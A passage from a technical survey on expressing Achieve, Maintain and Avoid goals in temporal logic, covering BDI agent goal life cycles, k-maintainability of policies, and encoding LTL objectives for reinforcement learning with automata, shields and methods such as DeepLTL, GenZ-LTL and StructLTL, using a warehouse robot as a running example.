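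The verdict is final only if the behaviour has ended. Applying LTLf after every step of an unfinished shift would give "false" from position 1, when the first order arrives, and "true" at position 6, but a later order would change the answer back to "false". Bauer and colleagues reject two-valued semantics for monitoring for this reason. A monitor for a running system can stay inconclusive until the task is known to have ended, and then give the LTLf answer.

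The "next" operator, ○, must be defined separately for the last state of a finite trace, because that state has no successor. ○P is false there in the strong version and true in the weak version. An order that arrives in the last state therefore violates the goal order ⇒ ○aisle only under the strong version.

On a finite trace, □◊T ("again and again") and ◊□T ("eventually for good") are also equivalent, because both are true exactly when T holds in the last state. A robot that stays away from its dock all day and returns for the final second satisfies both, so an analyst who wants it to return regularly has to state an interval, such as at least once an hour.

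## Achieve and maintain goals in symbolic agent programs

Analysts write KAOS goals while they design a system, but the finished software often doesn't represent them. A warehouse robot could satisfy order ⇒ ◊delivered by running a fixed sequence of movements. If a pallet then blocks its route, the sequence fails, and nothing in the program records that the goods still have to arrive. A program that stores the goal separately from the plan can check whether the goods have arrived and look for another route if they haven't.

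Many languages for symbolic agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent stores its beliefs about its surroundings, its desires (or goals), and its intentions, which are the courses of action it has committed to. It repeatedly updates its beliefs, picks a goal and carries out a step of a plan for it. In languages such as AgentSpeak(L), JACK and Jadex, the programmer supplies a library of plans and specifies which goal each plan serves and when the agent may use it. An agent "believes" φ if φ follows from its stored beliefs, even if φ is false.

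### When an agent may drop a goal

A robot that gives up at the first blocked aisle gets little done, and one that never gives up keeps searching for goods that burned in a fire. Cohen and Levesque dealt with this problem in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) by defining a persistent goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if:

1. it has the goal that p be true at some later time,
2. it believes that p is false now, and
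3. it will not drop the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

The robot may drop its delivery if the goods are destroyed, but not just because an aisle is blocked. The third condition resembles a Maintain goal with a release condition, T W N, because the agent keeps its commitment unless it comes to believe that it has succeeded or can't succeed.

An agent drops a persistent goal based on its beliefs, so having the goal doesn't guarantee success. If a faulty sensor indicates a delivery that never took place, the robot may drop the goal, and order ⇒ ◊delivered can be false.

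### One life cycle for different goals

In *Goals in Agent Systems* (2008), van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff compare the kinds of goal in existing agent languages and propose a single life cycle for them. They define a goal as a set of preferred courses of events that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. This effort distinguishes a goal from a specification, which a program can satisfy by luck. A goal in this sense belongs to one agent, whereas a KAOS goal belongs to the whole system.

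A newly adopted goal is suspended and has no plan. Once the goal becomes active, the agent makes a plan and carries it out step by step. If the plan gets stuck, the agent discards it but keeps the goal, and makes another plan. The agent also makes another plan if one finishes and the goal is still active. It can drop an active goal, or suspend the goal and keep the unfinished plan for later.

Each rule attached to the goal pairs a condition on the agent's beliefs with the action "activate", "suspend" or "drop". The agent checks one set of rules while it has an unfinished plan and another while it has none. Rules for suspending and dropping take priority over planning and acting, so the agent never takes another step towards a goal it should already have dropped.

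Achievement and maintenance goals differ only in their rules:

| Change | Achievement goal for φ | Reactive maintenance goal for φ |
|---|---|---|
| The goal becomes active | at once | when the agent believes φ is false |
| The agent suspends it | under no standard rule | when the agent believes φ and has no unfinished plan |
| The agent drops it | when the agent believes φ or a failure condition | never |

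The failure condition is meant to describe circumstances in which φ cannot be achieved. If the programmer chooses it well, the agent drops the goal in the same cases that Cohen and Levesque's third condition allows. If the programmer instead writes "the first route is blocked", the agent gives up too early.

The rules about unfinished plans also affect how the agent behaves. Suppose a robot has a maintenance goal whose condition φ is a charge of at least 20%, and its plan is to drive to the dock and charge fully. The goal becomes active at 19%. The charge reaches 20% soon after the robot docks, but the agent can't suspend the goal until the plan ends, so the robot stays until its battery is full. If the agent suspended the goal as soon as φ held again, the robot would leave with 20% and soon have to return.

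Van Riemsdijk and colleagues give this reactive goal the formula □(¬φ → ◊φ), which means that whenever φ is false, it later becomes true. They also describe a version that ends when some condition ψ occurs, and write it as □(¬φ → ◊φ) U ψ, with the □ inside the "until". This is probably a slip, because unless ψ holds at the start, the formula requires □(¬φ → ◊φ) at the first position, and that requirement continues forever, even after ψ occurs. Their program drops the goal when ψ occurs, so it can satisfy the description in words but violate the formula.

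### Building richer goals from two basic ones

Some tasks need both achieve and maintain goals. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) gives the example of a software assistant that arranges a meeting. It has to find a time, and then the participants have to remain available until the meeting takes place. A second example is an assistant that must not book travel until someone has approved the budget, written (¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved.

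Dastani and colleagues translate a few useful LTL formulas into two basic goals that several agent languages already support, because allowing any LTL formula as a goal might require extensive changes to a language. A(φ) is the goal of achieving φ, and M(φ, τ) is the goal of maintaining φ until τ is true. M(φ, ⊥) is the goal of maintaining φ indefinitely, because ⊥ is never true.

| Goal in LTL | Meaning | Basic goals that the agent adopts |
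|---|---|---|
| ◊φ | Reach φ. | A(φ), unless φ already holds |
| □φ | Keep φ. | A(φ) if φ is false, then M(φ, ⊥) |
| φ U τ | Keep φ until τ. | A(φ) if φ is false, then M(φ, τ) |
| ◊(τ ∧ □φ) | Reach τ, and keep φ from then on. | A(φ ∧ τ), then M(φ, ⊥) |
| ◊(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) | Reach τ, and keep φ from then until τ′. | A(φ ∧ τ), then M(φ, τ′) |
| □(τ → (φ U τ′)) | Whenever τ occurs, keep φ until τ′. | M(φ, τ′) each time φ ∧ τ holds |

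The meeting goal has the fifth form, with "meeting scheduled" as τ, "participants available" as φ and "meeting occurs" as τ′. The agent first adopts the goal of achieving φ and τ together. Achieving τ alone wouldn't be enough, because the participants might be unavailable when the agent has to start keeping them available. The agent suspends the full temporal goal while it pursues this basic goal. When φ ∧ τ holds, the agent reactivates the temporal goal, then replaces it with M(φ, τ′). Rules for goals take priority over rules for actions, so the agent can't undo φ in between.

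In the sixth form, the agent suspends the temporal goal instead of dropping it, because τ may occur again.

Dastani and colleagues prove a correctness result for each of the six forms. Once the temporal goal is active, the agent's beliefs from then on satisfy its formula, provided the run is fair, meaning that the agent applies infinitely often every rule that is applicable infinitely often. The proofs also assume that the basic goals work:

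- If the agent has adopted A(φ), it eventually believes φ.
- If it has adopted M(φ, τ), it believes φ until it believes τ, and it does eventually believe τ (unless τ is ⊥, in which case it believes φ forever).

The proof for ◊(τ ∧ □φ) uses these assumptions in turn. If the agent does not yet believe φ ∧ τ, it adopts A(φ ∧ τ), and by the first assumption there is a later position j at which it believes both. It then adopts M(φ, ⊥), and by the second assumption it believes φ from there on. So τ and □φ are both true at j. Because the proof assumes that the agent succeeds at each basic goal, a programmer can conclude that combining these goals introduces no new errors, but not that any particular robot can keep its battery charged.

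The results for □φ and φ U τ also require φ to hold already when the temporal goal is active. A robot that adopts □docked while it is in the aisle must first drive to the dock, so its behaviour from the moment of adoption satisfies only ◊□docked. The rules for φ U τ can also cause unnecessary work. If the robot is in the aisle with a full battery, docked U charged is already true, but the rules still send the robot to the dock because they check only whether φ holds.

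The sixth form matches the KAOS goal low ⇒ docked U charged. Its correctness result assumes that τ implies φ, which here means that the robot must already be in its dock whenever its battery runs low. A more practical goal is low ⇒ ◊(docked ∧ (docked U charged)), which gives the robot time to reach the dock. The list does not include this combination of the fifth and sixth forms.

The KAOS Achieve pattern C ⇒ ◊T is on the list only as a special case of the sixth form, which reduces to □(τ → ◊τ′) when φ is always true. To respond to an order, the agent would then adopt a maintain goal with nothing to maintain and rely on the second assumption for the delivery to happen. It would be more sensible to program the agent to adopt a new ◊delivered goal with each order.

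The second assumption is also too strong for the travel example. Dastani and colleagues allow that the budget may be outside the agent's control, in which case the agent can only wait. If nobody ever approves the budget, an assistant that books nothing has behaved perfectly but still violates the goal, so W would fit better than U.

In the meeting example, Dastani and colleagues want the assistant to negotiate a new time if a key participant drops out. The formula allows this, since ◊ is satisfied if the second booking lasts, but the program may not do it. The agent drops the temporal goal as soon as it adopts M(φ, τ′). If a participant then becomes unavailable, the rules suspend the maintain goal, and none of them makes the agent schedule another meeting. The program therefore covers only the case in which the first booking lasts, unless the implementation of the basic maintain goal handles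 rescheduling itself.

### Repairing a violation or preventing it

Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006), in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*, distinguished reactive from proactive pursuit of a maintenance goal. A reactive agent restores the condition after it becomes false, while a proactive agent predicts that it will become false and acts beforehand. Both keep the goal while the condition holds, whereas they would drop an achievement goal once its condition held, as Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues describe in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*.

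A robot should keep at least 20% charge. It uses one percentage point per minute of driving, and the dock is never more than ten minutes away. If the robot is reactive, it turns back when its charge falls to 19% and reaches the dock with at least 9%.

A reactive agent, like a thermostat, acts only after the maintained condition T has become false, so it can't satisfy □T if it ever has something to repair. For example, an agent that recharges only once its charge has fallen below 20 has already violated □(charge ≥ 20). If every repair succeeds, the agent satisfies the weaker □(¬T → ◊T), which is equivalent to □◊T. If every repair also finishes within a time limit d, it satisfies ¬T ⇒ ◊≤d T.

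The word "maintenance" does not make this difference clear. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines a maintenance goal as a proposition that must be true in every state the agent passes through. The reactive robot fails to satisfy its maintenance goal under this definition.

A charge of 19% is harmless in itself, however. The owner probably cares more that the robot never stops in the middle of an aisle, and the reactive robot does satisfy □(charge > 0). Reactive repair of one condition can therefore guarantee strict maintenance of a weaker one, if the margin between them is large enough. Here the margin must cover the longest drive to the dock. If a heavy load triples the robot's consumption, ten minutes of driving uses 30 percentage points of charge, and a robot that turns back at 19% may not arrive.

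A proactive robot can use more of its battery than a reactive one. Suppose it has 15% charge, uses one percentage point per minute, and receives an order that takes four minutes to collect and three to deliver, after which the dock is five minutes away. The whole trip uses 12 points, so the robot can accept the order. With 11% charge, it would recharge first. The reactive robot would return to the dock in both cases.

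Proactive maintenance sometimes means refraining from an action, such as accepting that order with too little charge. This is hard to express with rules that only test current beliefs, so van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave it out of their framework. An agent can instead look several steps ahead and avoid actions that would lead to a violation. If its predictions are correct and a safe action is always available, it can satisfy □T itself.

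But the guarantee depends on the prediction. A four-minute detour would lengthen the 12-minute trip to 16 minutes, and the robot with 15% charge would get stuck. In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) note that an agent that can't predict its battery use has to maintain its charge reactively, with a more conservative threshold such as 20%. They describe a scheduler that handles both kinds of maintenance, so one agent can use prediction where it is reliable and a safety margin where it isn't.

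### Restoring a condition when nothing interferes

Even □◊T can be too strong a requirement for a reactive agent. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues consider a customer service department that should keep its inbox empty. If messages arrive faster than anyone can answer them, the inbox may never be empty again, however hard the staff work. The formula □◊empty is then false, just as it would be if the staff ignored every message. The formula doesn't distinguish the two cases because it refers only to the states that occur, not to whether the agent or its environment caused them.

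Their alternative, k-maintainability, depends on what the agent achieves when left alone for k steps. The model lists the possible states, the agent's actions and the outside events that can occur in each state. A policy chooses the agent's action in each state. It k-maintains T if it reaches T within k steps from every state that its actions and outside events can together produce, provided no outside event occurs during those steps. After an interruption, the agent again has up to k undisturbed steps to reach T.

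Baral and colleagues illustrate this with two buffers that hold up to three objects each. Objects arrive in the first buffer at unpredictable times. The agent can move an object to the second buffer or process one already there, which removes it. The goal is to keep the first buffer empty. No policy guarantees □◊T, because new objects can keep arriving before the agent has finished. But the goal is 6-maintainable. In the worst case both buffers are full, and the agent needs three steps to process the objects in the second buffer and three more to move the others across. Emptying the second buffer again takes three more steps, so the goal of keeping both buffers empty is 9-maintainable.

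A system can also satisfy □◊T without being k-maintainable for any k. If only a passing colleague can open the door to the charging dock, and one always comes by eventually, the robot gets charged again and again but can't reach the dock without help.

LTL can express k-maintenance if each state also records whether an outside event has just produced it. With "interfered" for this, and one time unit per step, the formula that Baral and colleagues give amounts to

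□◊≤k (T ∨ interfered)

It resembles the watchdog timer's goal, in which the disappearance of the threshold condition also cancels the duty to raise an alarm. Taken literally, however, it gives the agent one step too many after each interruption. For k = 0 it becomes □(T ∨ interfered), which excuses every state that an outside event has just produced, while the definition requires T to hold there as well. For k ≥ 1, a formula that matches the definition is

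□(◊≤k T ∨ ○◊≤k−1 interfered)

so that only an event during the next k steps counts as an excuse. Unlike □◊T, both versions are safety properties, since an observer who sees k undisturbed steps without T knows that the policy has failed.

### The cost of finding a policy

A shortest-path search isn't enough to find such a policy. In one of Baral and colleagues' examples, the agent can reach T by a two-step route or a three-step route, but the shorter one passes through a state where an outside event can push the agent into a dead end. The agent therefore has to take the longer route when k = 3, and no suitable policy exists when k = 2.

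Their algorithm finds this out by keeping a lower bound on the number of undisturbed steps that each state needs to reach T. It raises a state's bound when even the best available action can lead to a state whose bound is too high. Once the bound exceeds k, the state is lost. Any state from which an outside event can lead to a lost state is also lost, even if T holds there. When nothing changes any more, the algorithm checks the initial states. If any of them is lost, there is no policy. Otherwise, in each remaining state where T is false, the agent should choose an action with the lowest bound.

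If the input lists every state and transition, the running time is at most proportional to k times the size of the input, so it is linear for a fixed k. A variant that accepts any finite k also runs in linear time. Baral and colleagues found that an existing algorithm for general LTL goals would take time exponential in k on this problem.

Listing every state is realistic only for small systems, since thirty true-or-false variables describe more than a billion states. If the input describes states by the values of such variables, the problem is EXP-complete, so some instances provably require exponential time. This holds even if k is 1, every action has a single predictable outcome and there is only one kind of outside event. If there are no outside events and k is fixed, the problem is in co-NP, so most of the difficulty comes from the outside events.

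In *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments*, Saribatur, Baral and Eiter use the same notion of maintenance to check whether an existing policy can maintain the conditions of its main goal when the environment stops interfering for a while.

Baral and colleagues exclude from their comparison the large body of research on Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses actions to maximize numerical reward. They do so because nobody knew how to express a goal like k-maintenance as a reward function.

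## Turning the categories into objectives for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. It has no plan library and no rules for adopting or dropping goals. An engineer who wants it to satisfy order ⇒ ◊delivered or staff ⇒ ¬aisle has to turn these formulas into rewards or use a learning method that accepts something other than rewards.

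### Markov decision processes with labels

Reinforcement learning usually models the learner's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state and depend only on the current state and action. A policy determines which action the learner takes, or the probability of each action. The learner typically doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to discover good policies by acting.

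Evaluating a temporal formula also requires knowing which propositions are true in each state. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a labelled MDP, in which a function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. If people are in the aisle with the robot in state s, for instance, L(s) contains "staff" and "aisle". A run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … produces the sequence L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and a formula is true or false of this sequence, as of any other behaviour.

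Because transitions are random, one policy can produce many runs. The satisfaction probability of a formula φ under a policy π, written Pr(π ⊨ φ), is the probability that a run under π satisfies φ.

KAOS requires every behaviour that the system can produce to satisfy the goal. The closest counterpart in reinforcement learning is a satisfaction probability of 1, which is slightly weaker. Suppose a door jams half the time, independently of earlier attempts. A robot that keeps trying gets through with probability 1, even though the door could jam every time.

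The model assumes that the labels from L are correct. If a real sensor misses a person, a system that never enters an aisle labelled "busy" may still hit someone. In KAOS terms, the system also needs an accuracy goal for its labels.

### How a summed reward changes an Avoid goal

A standard learner maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This sum ranks behaviours but does not forbid any, so every goal included in it becomes an Optimize goal. Violating a goal lowers the total, but enough reward elsewhere can make up for it.

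Suppose the robot can deliver an order by two routes. The short route takes 5 steps and enters an occupied aisle with probability 0.05. The long route takes 20 steps and never does. The robot receives a reward of 1 at delivery, minus a penalty c if it entered the occupied aisle on the way. The routes are then worth

- short route: γ⁵(1 − 0.05c)
- long route: γ²⁰

and the long route wins only if

c > (1 − γ¹⁵)/0.05

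This threshold is about 10.7 for γ = 0.95 and 2.8 for γ = 0.99. With a penalty of 5, the robot takes the short route when γ = 0.95 and the long route when γ = 0.99. An engineer who changes γ to make deliveries faster or training more stable may therefore change how the robot behaves around people in the aisle without noticing.

The threshold also depends on the risk. If the short route enters an occupied aisle with probability 0.01, the penalty has to exceed about 54 at γ = 0.95. For any fixed penalty, the short route is still optimal if the risk is small enough.

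A very large penalty also has side effects. With c = 30 and the long route blocked, the short route has a negative value, so the robot stays in its dock. The owner might agree with that decision, but it results from a penalty that someone chose for a different situation.

A hard Avoid constraint instead admits only policies that enter an occupied aisle with probability 0. The long route is then optimal at every discount factor, and nobody has to choose c. But if every route carries some risk, even one in a million, the constraint rules out all deliveries.

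A constraint with a small tolerance avoids this, but it can have odd results. Suppose the robot may enter an occupied aisle with probability at most 0.01 per trip, and the short route has a 0.05 probability of this. The robot can then take the short route on a random fifth of its trips, since 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. This policy delivers faster on average than the long route alone, but each short trip is as dangerous as before.

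### Encoding Achieve, Maintain and Avoid goals

| Goal | Addition to the MDP | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| ◊T, Achieve once | an end to the episode when T holds | probability of reaching T |
| C ⇒ ◊≤d T, Achieve with a deadline | a counter for the oldest unmet trigger | probability of never missing the deadline |
| C ⇒ ¬T, Avoid | a failure state, a separate cost or a filter on actions | probability of never failing, or a limit on failures |
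| C ⇒ T W N, Maintain with release | a record of whether the demand is active | as for Avoid |
| C ⇒ ◊T, repeated response | an automaton that tracks waiting triggers | probability that no trigger waits forever |

For a single Achieve goal, ◊T, the learner can receive a reward of 1 when it first reaches T, after which the episode ends. Without discounting, the expected total reward is the probability of reaching T. With discounting, reaching T sooner earns more, so a fast policy that sometimes fails can score higher than a slow one that always succeeds. A single Cease goal works the same way with ¬T as the target.

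A deadline requires a counter because the robot's position doesn't indicate how long an order has waited. For a three-second deadline, the counter needs the same five values as the monitor for this goal. The policy needs the counter too, since the best route may depend on how much time is left. With one-second steps, a one-hour deadline needs 3,602 values, and the learner may have to combine each of them with every state of the warehouse.

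One way to encode an Avoid goal is with an absorbing failure state, which the learner enters at the first violation and never leaves, and in which it earns nothing. Discounting weakens this encoding. On the short route, the robot would lose its delivery reward with probability 0.05, as with c = 1 in the earlier calculation, so the short route still has the higher expected discounted return at both discount factors. If the learner instead maximises the undiscounted probability of delivering without a violation, the long route is better, with a probability of 1 compared with 0.95 for the short route.

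Another option is a constrained MDP, which keeps the cost of violations separate from the reward and limits that cost. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık et al., 2025) uses a strict version of this idea. A function h is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. From each state, the learner estimates the largest value of h it will encounter from then on. A single unsafe state makes this maximum positive, however many safe states there are, whereas in a sum good steps can offset a bad one.

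The constraint requires the maximum to be zero or less wherever some policy can achieve this. Where a violation is unavoidable, training aims to minimize the worst one. Training still penalizes violations, but it adjusts the penalty separately for each state, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a single c in advance.

A shield is a filter between the learner and its environment that blocks dangerous actions. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. Unlike a penalty, which teaches the robot only after it has made a mistake, a shield can prevent violations during training. But it needs a model of what each action could lead to, so that it can also block actions that make a later violation unavoidable, such as leaving the dock with too little charge to return. Like any monitor that intervenes, a shield can't control where people walk, so at best it can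 enforce staff ⇒ ○¬aisle.

A Maintain goal C ⇒ T uses the same encodings, with ¬T as the condition to avoid. If the goal has a release condition, the MDP must also record whether the demand is active. For example, a robot with a half-full battery may leave its dock only if the battery hasn't run low since the last full charge.

### Running an automaton alongside the MDP

The goal order ⇒ ◊delivered has no final target, because another order can arrive after every delivery. A Büchi automaton can track it with two states, "idle" when no order is waiting and "waiting" otherwise. The automaton moves to "waiting" when an order arrives without a delivery at the same step, and back to "idle" when a delivery occurs. The goal holds exactly when the automaton is in "idle" infinitely often, so "idle" is the accepting state.

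The learner acts in the product of the MDP and the automaton, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action on the basis of both s and q.
2. The automaton reads the labels L(s) and moves from q to its next state.
3. The MDP selects the next state at random, with the usual probabilities for s and the chosen action.

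In the behaviour with orders at positions 1 and 4 and a delivery at position 6, the automaton moves to "waiting" after reading position 1 and back to "idle" after reading position 6. The second order doesn't change its state.

The product is itself an MDP, so ordinary learning algorithms apply to it. The automaton state provides the memory that the goal requires, so at the same junction the robot can turn towards the shelves if an order is waiting and towards its dock if none is. As Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL*, a program can simply update the automaton state as it runs, without constructing the whole product in advance.

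For some goals, such as ◊□docked, the automaton has to guess when the robot's final stay in its dock has begun. Hahn and colleagues use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which are deterministic after an initial phase of guessing. Unrestricted guessing wouldn't work, because the right guess might depend on events that haven't happened yet. The learner makes the guess through an extra action that changes the automaton's state but doesn't move the robot. If the robot leaves its dock after this action, the run fails.

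### Why rewards for accepting states can mislead

An obvious reward for a Büchi automaton, 1 for each visit to an accepting state and 0 otherwise, depends on how frequent the visits are, although the goal only requires that there be infinitely many.

Jackermeier and Abate illustrate the problem with an example adapted from Voloshin and colleagues. Action a leads with certainty to an endless cycle that visits an accepting state at every second step. Action b leads with probability 0.99 to a cycle that visits one at every step, and with probability 0.01 to a dead end. Their discounted values are

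- action a: 1/(1 − γ²)
- action b: 0.99/(1 − γ)

Action a satisfies the goal with probability 1, but b has the higher value for every discount factor γ above about 0.01. At γ = 0.95, a has value 10.3 and b has value 19.8. Raising γ towards 1, which helped in the example with two routes, doesn't help here. Maximising the average reward per step doesn't help either, since a averages 0.5 and b averages 0.99.

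A different error arises when the reward must be tied in advance to one way of satisfying the goal. Hahn and colleagues demonstrate this on a two-by-two grid. The learner must eventually stay forever in one of two good cells and must never enter a bad one. From the starting cell, the action "go" leads to the first good cell with probability p and to the second with probability 1 − p. The right strategy is to go once and then rest in whichever cell the learner reaches, which always succeeds.

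An earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues uses a separate reward function for each alternative. If only the first cell earns a reward, a learner that lands in the second has to move on and may enter the bad cell. The learner succeeds with probability 1/(2 − p) when it aims for the first cell and 1/(1 + p) when it aims for the second, so both probabilities are two thirds when p = 0.5.

### Repairing the reward

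Hahn and colleagues' solution adds a sink state that the run cannot leave. Whenever the automaton takes an accepting transition, the run moves to the sink with a small probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues as before. The learner maximises the probability of reaching the sink.

A run with infinitely many accepting transitions gets infinitely many chances to enter the sink, so it enters with probability 1. A run with only k accepting transitions enters with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is small if ζ is close enough to 1. In the two-action example, action a reaches the sink with probability 1 and action b with probability 0.99, so the learner now prefers action a.

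To show that this works in general, let a(π) be the probability that policy π satisfies the automaton's condition and p(π) the probability that it reaches the sink. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into the part of the product where it will remain. Then

a(π) ≤ p(π) ≤ a(π) + (1 − ζ)f

If the error (1 − ζ)f is always smaller than the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best, the policy with the highest p also has the highest a. Suppose the best policy succeeds with probability 0.90, the next best with 0.89, and f is at most 50. Then any ζ between 0.9998 and 1 works. If some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory. Otherwise the required value depends on the MDP, which the learner doesn't know.

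Hahn and colleagues tested the construction on 21 models with up to 122 states, and a model checker confirmed the probabilities the learner found. In one model, called "deferred", the choice of ζ matters in practice even though theory allows any value. The learner chooses between a chain of states that has many accepting transitions but ends in failure and a chain that has none but ends in success. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, a learner with a low ζ rated the two chains equally and chose between them at random. With a high enough ζ, it always chose the successful chain.

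A high ζ also delays the reward. With ζ = 0.9998, a successful run passes through 5,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the sink. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the original construction requires long episodes and replace it with a reward scheme equivalent to a discounted objective with a biased discount. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses average rewards for continuing tasks.

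Voloshin and colleagues introduced eventual discounting, which discounts a reward by the number of accepting visits so far and ignores the steps between them. At γ = 0.95, actions a and b are then worth 19 and 18.8, so the learner prefers a. But a policy that delivers after a thousand steps scores as well as one that delivers after ten. Jackermeier and Abate consider speed important in practice, so they discount every step and accept that their learner may not maximise the satisfaction probability. Their objective therefore treats even an Achieve goal partly as an Optimize goal.

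### Reward machines and ranked goals

Engineers can also use a reward machine, a finite automaton whose transitions produce rewards, to reward events based on history without reducing everything to one formula. For the robot, a machine with the states "idle" and "waiting" could give a reward of 1 for a delivery in "waiting" and 0 for a delivery in "idle". The robot then gets no reward for delivering goods that nobody ordered, whereas order ⇒ ◊delivered alone would permit such deliveries.

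*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines reward machines with Büchi automata and orders their objectives lexicographically. The learner first maximises the probability of satisfying the Büchi condition, and uses the discounted reward only to choose among the policies that achieve this maximum.

For the two delivery routes, an engineer could rank the Avoid goal first, delivery second and speed third. The robot would then take the long route without needing a penalty, because the short route does worse on the Avoid goal. If the long route were blocked, the robot would stay where it is. Under a lexicographic order like this one, even a difference of one in a billion on the first goal outweighs any difference on the second.

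There may also be no best policy. In an example from *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, the learner chooses at each step between action a, which earns 1, and action b, which earns 0, but the primary goal requires b infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing a forever would earn 10 but violate the goal. Choosing b at every hundredth step satisfies the goal and earns within 0.0001 of 10, and choosing it at every thousandth step earns slightly more. Any policy that satisfies the goal can be improved by postponing b, so the learner can only approach the optimum. The same freedom to postpone makes an unbounded Achieve goal unrealizable in KAOS. Here too, a deadline solves the problem, because there is a best policy if b must occur at least once every hundred steps.

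### Policies for formulas they have not seen

Each of these methods trains a policy for one formula. Jackermeier and Abate instead train a single policy, called DeepLTL, that can follow new formulas without further training. During training, the policy is given random sequences of steps, each with conditions to reach and conditions to avoid. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for meeting a condition it should avoid, and either event ends the episode.

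For a new formula, the software builds the automaton and searches it for paths that lead to an accepting cycle. It turns each path into a sequence of conditions to reach and avoid. The policy follows the sequence it rates most promising, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

The tests took place in a grid of letters and two simulated worlds of coloured zones. In one of these, a robot senses the zones by lidar, which measures distances with light. A typical formula was

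¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f))))

which requires reaching b before a, then d before c, and then f before e. DeepLTL satisfied this formula in 97% of episodes. Across 16 formulas that it hadn't encountered in training, its success rate was between 86% and 100%, averaged over five training runs with 500 episodes each. One of the two older methods in the comparison achieved between 7% and 100%, and the other between 0% and 100%.

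DeepLTL is less reliable on Avoid goals because its reward lets the agent trade them off. In the two-route example, a violation makes the robot lose the reward of 1 and incur a penalty of 1. This is roughly equivalent to c = 2, which is too small to make the robot take the long route even at γ = 0.99.

Guo and colleagues' method, GenZ-LTL, pursues one subgoal at a time and applies its hard constraint to the conditions that the policy should avoid. In their comparison on 16 finite tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 93% to 100% of episodes and violated the formula in at most 2%, while DeepLTL succeeded in 71% to 97% and violated it in up to 12%.

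DeepLTL scores lower in Guo and colleagues' experiments than in its own paper, even on some of the same formulas. It satisfied the formula above in 81% of their episodes, compared with 97% in its own paper. They ran every policy deterministically, whereas DeepLTL normally samples its actions from a learned distribution, and this may explain part of the difference. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

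The difference in safety was larger on six endless tasks, in which the policy had to visit some places repeatedly, or remain in one, while never entering others. Test episodes were ten times as long as training episodes. GenZ-LTL violated the Avoid part in 0% to 7% of episodes and DeepLTL in 4% to 39%. Both had their highest rate on the same task, which was to keep visiting the blue and green zones without ever entering a yellow or magenta one.

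Even 7% is a poor result for a goal that requires something never to happen. If each further stretch of the same length carried the same risk, GenZ-LTL would have a 52% probability of violating the goal within ten stretches, and its probability of satisfying the goal over an infinite behaviour would be 0. A hard constraint in the training objective reduces violations considerably, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will never violate the goal.

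GenZ-LTL can also abandon a subgoal. Suppose the robot must reach either a place that is both blue and green or a magenta zone. If blue and green never overlap, the first option is impossible. After a time limit based on how long subgoals took in training, the policy switches to the other option. This resembles the rule that an agent may drop a goal it believes to be impossible, but GenZ-LTL relies on elapsed time, which can't distinguish an impossible subgoal from a slow one.

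Pursuing one subgoal at a time can cause failure. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) built a world in which all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one, so a robot that needs both colours has to visit green first. Their method, StructLTL, describes each step with a short logical formula and takes later steps into account when acting on the current one. Its success rate on 18 unseen finite tasks was between 80% and 99%, averaged over ten training runs with 512 episodes each.

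| Test | Measure | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 finite tasks, by Guo and colleagues | success | 71–97% | 93–100% | not tested |
| Six endless tasks, by Guo and colleagues | violations | 4–39% | 0–7% | not tested |
| Three tasks that require looking ahead, by Jackermeier and colleagues | success | 78–89% | 49–65% | 92–94% |
| Six tasks with new combinations of three conditions, by Jackermeier and colleagues | success | 4–78% | 45–77% | 77–97% |

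In the last row, GenZ-LTL ran without its technique for simplifying sensor data, which doesn't work in the simulated warehouse used for these tests. The policies had trained on combinations of at most two conditions, such as carrying a crate while in region B.

StructLTL did worse than the reduced GenZ-LTL on one warehouse task, succeeding in 80% of episodes compared with 93%. Each new method did best overall in tests that its own developers chose. The test formulas were new but used propositions from training, so the results show that policies can recombine familiar conditions in new temporal patterns. All three methods assume that the labels are correct.

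### Goals that hold by degrees or in a percentage of cases

Requirements engineers have also extended KAOS to goals that a system can meet partially. In *Fuzzy Goals for Requirements-driven Adaptation*, Baresi, Pasquale and Spoletini give a goal a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. Their example is a laundry system that should always have fewer than five dirty items. The ordinary formula is false for both six items and sixty, while the fuzzy version gives six a high score and sixty a low one. They also define fuzzy temporal operators, such as "almost always" and "within around t".

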